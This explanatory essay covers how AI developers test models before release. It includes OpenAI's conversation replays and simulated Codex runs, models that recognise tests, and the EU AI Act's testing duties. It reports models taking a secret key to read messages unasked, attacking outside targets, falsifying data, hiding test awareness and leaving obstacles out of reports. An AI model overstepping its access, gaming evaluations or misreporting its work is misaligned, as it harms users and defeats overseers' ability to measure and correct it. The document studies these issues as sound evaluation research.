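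Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one takes much less work than a replay. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It was closer in eight of the eleven categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. Developers care most about large changes but can't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so a forecast of a small change deserves less trust than a forecast of a large one.

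The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence slightly. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The audit for unlisted problems, when run on a replay of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before the release. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other problems, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in those ChatGPT releases.

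### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the rates of misbehaviour in this replay and in production came from the test environment. They then compared this replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of changes in what people asked.

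Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software in the test than in production, which they have since corrected. Google's engineers look for this kind of skew in their pipelines.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. An independent auditor could use the same public conversations to compare models from different companies.

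### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the old model wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation, and the new model adds only one reply. The conversation might have gone differently if the new model had written those answers too. After ten messages of praise from a flattering model, a person may ask a bolder question that no stored conversation contains. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts much, but it still lists multi-turn simulation as a possible area for improvement.

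Tests built from old conversations also miss new uses. New tools, world events and the seasons can change what people ask, and people may give a more capable model tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. Even while the same model was in use, the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between successive models. The researchers therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

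The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it, as the company ran it, to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke such failures, and real incidents are a good source of those tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and built tests from the failures. It found that better results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in production.

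### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's actions are harder to replay than a chat. If the original task involved deleting files or sending messages, an unreleased model with live tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the record of the original run, the program code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

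To check the realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol continue them. A monitoring model looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports 34 such cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user had asked it to investigate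 duplicate notifications, and without asking, it took a service's secret key and used it to read messages.

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 34 versus 73. Astra also had fewer minor faults, though it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. But the judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat less convincing than in the earlier experiment. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use Codex differently.

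### Models that recognise tests

Resemblance to real use matters more if the model can tell when it is in a test. A tester wants a sample of how the model behaves with users. If the model behaves differently whenever it notices a test, the tester gets a sample of something else. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not recognise them. Then

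measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the cases it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If it recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.04%, a hundredth of the rate in real use. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written before its answers for statements that it was in a test of its behaviour, and separately for any mention of how someone would grade or monitor it.

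| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test | Reasoning considers grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model also correctly identified ordinary coding and mathematics tests almost every time, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. Its reasoning mentions a test much less often because a model that can recognise a test when asked does not always notice one unprompted. A model may also notice a test without writing that it has, and a search of its reasoning would miss this.

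Replays were no easier to recognise than real conversations in that study. In the replayed Codex tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra rather than flaws in the simulation.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found higher rates of test recognition in its own artificial scenarios. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. The older GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the first setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of how the model would behave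 elsewhere, because the recognition rates were high and the testing period was short.

The trend continued with the next version. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

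### Whether recognition changes the results

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as models whose recognition of being tested has already affected their behaviour in some tests. The Claude experiment is the more direct evidence because it changed that recognition. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, but when its researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention may also have disturbed other parts of the model, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of its behaviour in use, but the original 0% was clearly too low.

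OpenAI took a simpler approach with GPT-6 Astra and excluded every Codex task in which Astra's or Sol's reasoning had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. Mentioned recognition of a test therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, but Astra could still have done better because it recognized tests without saying so in its written reasoning.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If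 Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, these runs are much weaker evidence of danger in actual use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then went beyond what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI published the results, AISI was still running experiments on how much believing the environment is simulated affects Astra's behavior.

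## What the EU AI Act requires

OpenAI set its own acceptance criteria for ChatGPT and was free to change them after the GPT-4o update went wrong. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require developers of some other AI systems, which it calls "high-risk", to set such criteria in advance and test against them. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants, assessing borrowers or ranking emergency calls. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

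### Four duties

Article 9 of the EU AI Act contains the main duty to test. Before developers sell a high-risk system or put it into service, they must test it against acceptance criteria ("prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds") that suit its purpose. For a system that ranks emergency calls, one threshold might be that it places no more than 1% of life-threatening calls low in the queue. Developers must also look for foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The article does not specify who decides what is acceptable, so the developer decides first.

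The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The start-up that compared sick older men with healthy students would have struggled to meet this requirement. Systems that involve no training still need suitable test data.

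Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to help achieve this. It must also resist attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, concludes that both robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. But "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how far its performance may fall. Developers have to decide both when they set thresholds under Article 9. Article 13 requires them to tell buyers what levels of accuracy and robustness they tested and which circumstances could lower them.

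Finally, after releasing a system, developers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 72*.

### A system that ranks emergency calls

An AI system might listen to the first half-minute of each emergency call and rank the waiting callers so that dispatchers can answer the most urgent first. None of these articles mentions conditions such as storms or dialects, so developers have to work out for themselves which ones to test.

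Storms happen every year, so a sudden flood of calls is a foreseeable risk. Suppose the dispatchers can handle two calls a minute. On an ordinary day, 1.5 arrive each minute, and hardly anyone waits, whatever their rank. In a storm, six arrive each minute, and a backlog grows as it did for Waymo's remote staff in the blackout. After 20 minutes, 80 callers are waiting, and the lowest-ranked caller will wait at least another 40 minutes. A ranking error that delays someone by a few seconds on an ordinary day could be fatal in a storm. A test of ranking accuracy would give the same score on both days, so the developer also needs to measure how long callers with life-threatening emergencies wait when the system is overloaded.

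The other conditions follow from the articles in a similar way:

| Basis in the Act | Condition | Possible test | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, foreseeable risks | A storm brings four times the usual calls | Play recorded calls to the whole system at four times the normal rate | The longest acceptable wait for a life-threatening call |
| Article 9, foreseeable misuse | Callers exaggerate to move up the queue | Have actors describe mild complaints in alarming words | How many such calls may move up |
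| Article 9, children and vulnerable groups | The caller is a child or has a speech impairment | Score these calls separately | The largest acceptable gap between groups |
| Article 10, geographical setting | Regional speech and local place names | Score recordings from each region separately | How small a group needs its own test |
| Article 15, errors in the surroundings | Poor lines, wind and sirens | Add noise and gaps to clear recordings, then compare with real bad lines | The worst line the system has to cope with |
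| Article 15, faults inside the system | The speech recognition stops answering | Make it time out and see whether callers return to their order of arrival | How soon the backup must take over |

Article 15 also requires developers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If a system that ranks emergency calls learned from ambulance crews' reports, a call it wrongly ranked last might never get an ambulance, so no report would correct the error.

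The Act sets no number for any of the decisions in the last column. Suppose the developer chooses a limit of 1% for life-threatening calls that end up low in the queue. By the 3/n rule for tests with no errors, it needs 300 such calls without an error to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. If 2% of all calls are life-threatening, that takes 15,000 calls. If 5% of callers speak a regional dialect, reaching the same confidence for them takes 300,000 calls. A rival that chose a limit of 5% and tested only the overall average would need about 60 life-threatening calls, or 3,000 calls in all. Both developers would have fixed a probabilistic threshold in advance, but the rival would need far fewer calls to show that it met its own. An authority could object that the rival's limit is not appropriate for emergency calls, but it would have no figure in the law to cite.

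### Sandboxes and tests in real conditions

The Act provides two legal forms of acceptance environment. One is the regulatory sandbox, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act* describes as a controlled environment where a developer can train, test and validate a new system for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the authorities. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to British financial regulation in 2016.

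Authorities must decide on a sandbox application within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. There is no fixed maximum stay because the length depends on the project's complexity. Tests in real conditions are optional, so a developer could leave a sandbox with legal advice and laboratory results but no experience of actual use. Marcelin mentions studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty, which is useful to companies but isn't evidence that the systems work better.

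The other form is a test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* gives the main conditions:

- The developer submits a test plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, this counts as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
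- The people involved give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard anything the system decides.
- The developer reports serious incidents and must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

People must also consent before they take part in a test, after receiving clear information about it and any inconvenience (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61*). The developer must date and document the consent and give each person a copy (euaiact.com, *Article 61*).

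These rules make sense for a test of hiring software, but they hardly fit emergency calls. Someone whose father has stopped breathing can't read a consent form before getting help. The Act waives consent where asking for it would make a test impossible, but only for law enforcement, which would not cover an ambulance service. A dispatcher can disregard the system's ranking of a call, but can't undo a 40-minute delay that the ranking has already caused.

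A silent trial would avoid the delay, because dispatchers would not see the rankings. It might also avoid the need for consent. The Act defines the subjects of a test as people who participate in it, and a developer could argue that callers do not participate in a trial that cannot affect them. In a sandbox, the authority and the developer agree on the safeguards, so they could settle this beforehand. The developer could also replay old recordings in a laboratory, as OpenAI does with conversations, though data protection law would still apply.

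At a centre with 1,000 calls a day, collecting 300,000 calls takes 300 days, which is longer than the basic six-month limit for a live test but within the extended limit. A test from April to September could miss every winter storm. The developer therefore needs recordings from several centres and from past storms, even if it gets permission for a live test.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, widened the scope for such tests. Article 60 previously covered only the purposes listed in Annex III and now also covers products such as medical devices. Member states may allow similar tests of AI in cars and aircraft, which remain mostly under separate safety laws. A robotaxi in Europe would therefore have to satisfy vehicle regulators first.

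### Who checks the result

The developer of the emergency-call system may assess it itself, and no outside organisation has to repeat a test or look at the results before release. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including the one that covers emergency calls. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the developer checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

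The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. According to VDE, a German engineering association, developers of these systems can use internal control only if they have applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For products such as medical devices, developers follow the existing approval procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

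A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned and documented the change in advance. This rule may not catch a fault like those that affected Claude. If the call system uses a language model rented from another company, that company could change its servers without anyone regarding the call system as modified.

National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system after its release and order corrections. If one company makes both the call system and the general-purpose model inside it, the European Commission's AI Office does this instead. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. These penalties give developers a reason to test honestly, but authorities usually investigate only after something has gone wrong.

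### Later dates and late standards

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The relevant date is when the developer first sold that type and model. A call system that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore go into a new public call centre in 2029 without having to meet the testing duties until August 2030. It would stay exempt until then if its design didn't change significantly, even if it got worse because the calls had changed.

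The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, which are meant to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level" into procedures that an engineer can follow. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the duties it covers. VDE names EN 18228 as the standard for risk management. In July 2026, the European Union still described the preparation of standards as delayed and called on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

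The delay affects developers differently. A maker of face recognition software or a regulated product may lose the option of assessing itself if there are no standards or official specifications to apply. The developer of the call system could still assess itself, but would have to do so without an official method for comparison.

The timetable is tight for other preparations too. Each country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A developer that applied on that day could wait until November for an answer, one month before the duties begin. Some sandboxes may open earlier, but Marcelin also lists timing among the problems researchers have found, along with the sandboxes' design and differences between countries. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after release is due by 2 September 2027, with an optional template for developers.

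### Paperwork or evidence

A developer that assesses its own system and sets its own thresholds might produce long documentation that contains little evidence. Annex IV of the Act offers some protection by requiring the technical documentation to include the metrics, information about the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An investigator can therefore see what the developer tested and when it set its thresholds, but a signed report of an easy test would also satisfy Annex IV.

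Lin and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. Their example is US automated driving. California required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged, meaning that the automated system stopped driving or the human took over. The reports described each company's testing, but companies chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low number did not show that one company's cars were safer than another's. The paper identifies four ways in which such data can fail to support a conclusion, and each could also affect the monitoring of a call system under Article 72:

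- **The measure is not the ability in question.** Complaints show what callers noticed, not whether the most urgent calls came first.
- **The counts ignore exposure.** Five complaints from 50,000 calls are a worse record than ten from 400,000.
- **The conditions differ.** A year without a storm reveals little about how the system copes with one.
- **The data depend on who collects them.** A centre that contacts patients afterwards will find more errors than one that waits for complaints, so the more careful centre will look worse.

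Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of these assumptions written before anyone interprets the data. A developer could easily include one in its monitoring plan. The paper is about comparing systems and doesn't examine the AI Act, so applying it to the Act is an inference. Its argument is a stronger objection to relying on Article 72 than on Article 9, because a developer designs an Article 9 test before release specifically to evaluate the system.

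Auditors have the related problem of deciding whether a developer's tests support its conclusion. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies, drew up 43 requirements for these audits, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led the team to add a 44th requirement, on components and services from outside suppliers. This requirement is relevant to the rented language model. The AI Act already requires the developer and such a supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will get.

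An audit of this kind starts with a precise claim. For example, a developer could claim that, at four times the normal call rate and with a stated level of line noise, at least 99% of callers with life-threatening emergencies reach a dispatcher within one minute. The auditor then checks whether the tests used that call rate and noise and included enough life-threatening calls, and whether the tested version is the one in service. An auditor who can only submit calls and look at the rankings will miss faults that the code or internal test results would reveal.

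Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried their requirements in real audits. Practitioners rated the requirements relevant and practical, but the ratings do not show whether audits based on them would find more faults. Still, the requirements suggest a reasonable way to judge a file under the Act. A file is evidence as well as paperwork if it contains precise claims, tests under the stated conditions and limits set beforehand. The Act makes such files possible but does not guarantee that every file will contain all three.

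### Who should set the thresholds

Setting a single maximum error rate in the Act would not solve this problem, because the same rate can be harmless in one use and disastrous in another. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in software that sorts job applications for a person to read, but not in software that ranks emergency calls, where an error could leave someone with a heart attack at the end of the queue. Emergency doctors and dispatchers know better than legislators how much harm each kind of error does, and a sector can revise its standard more quickly than the EU can amend a law.

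When thresholds are left to each sector, developers set their own until someone in the sector sets a shared one, and the loosest limit is the least expensive to test. A common rule could help without setting the limit, by requiring every developer to publish the conditions it tested, the number of cases, the uncertainty of each result and the results for important groups. Buyers could then see that one call system's limit was based on 300,000 calls and another's on 3,000.

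### Australia and the United States

Australia's standard for government agencies focuses more on the version in service. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* calls for formal tests on a numbered version, and the results determine whether that version goes into production. Agencies should retest AI systems more thoroughly after changes than they would ordinary software, because a small change to an AI system can have large effects. A system that keeps learning can change without a new version number, so it needs closer monitoring.

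An agency that buys a system may have to install it in its own environment before formal testing begins. Under that approach, a call centre would test the ranking software on its own telephone lines with its own dispatchers. The EU AI Act requires the centre to follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system, but leaves testing before release to the developer.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that also covers reliability, safety and resilience. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that neither this framework nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives auditors enough detail on how to carry out a robustness audit.
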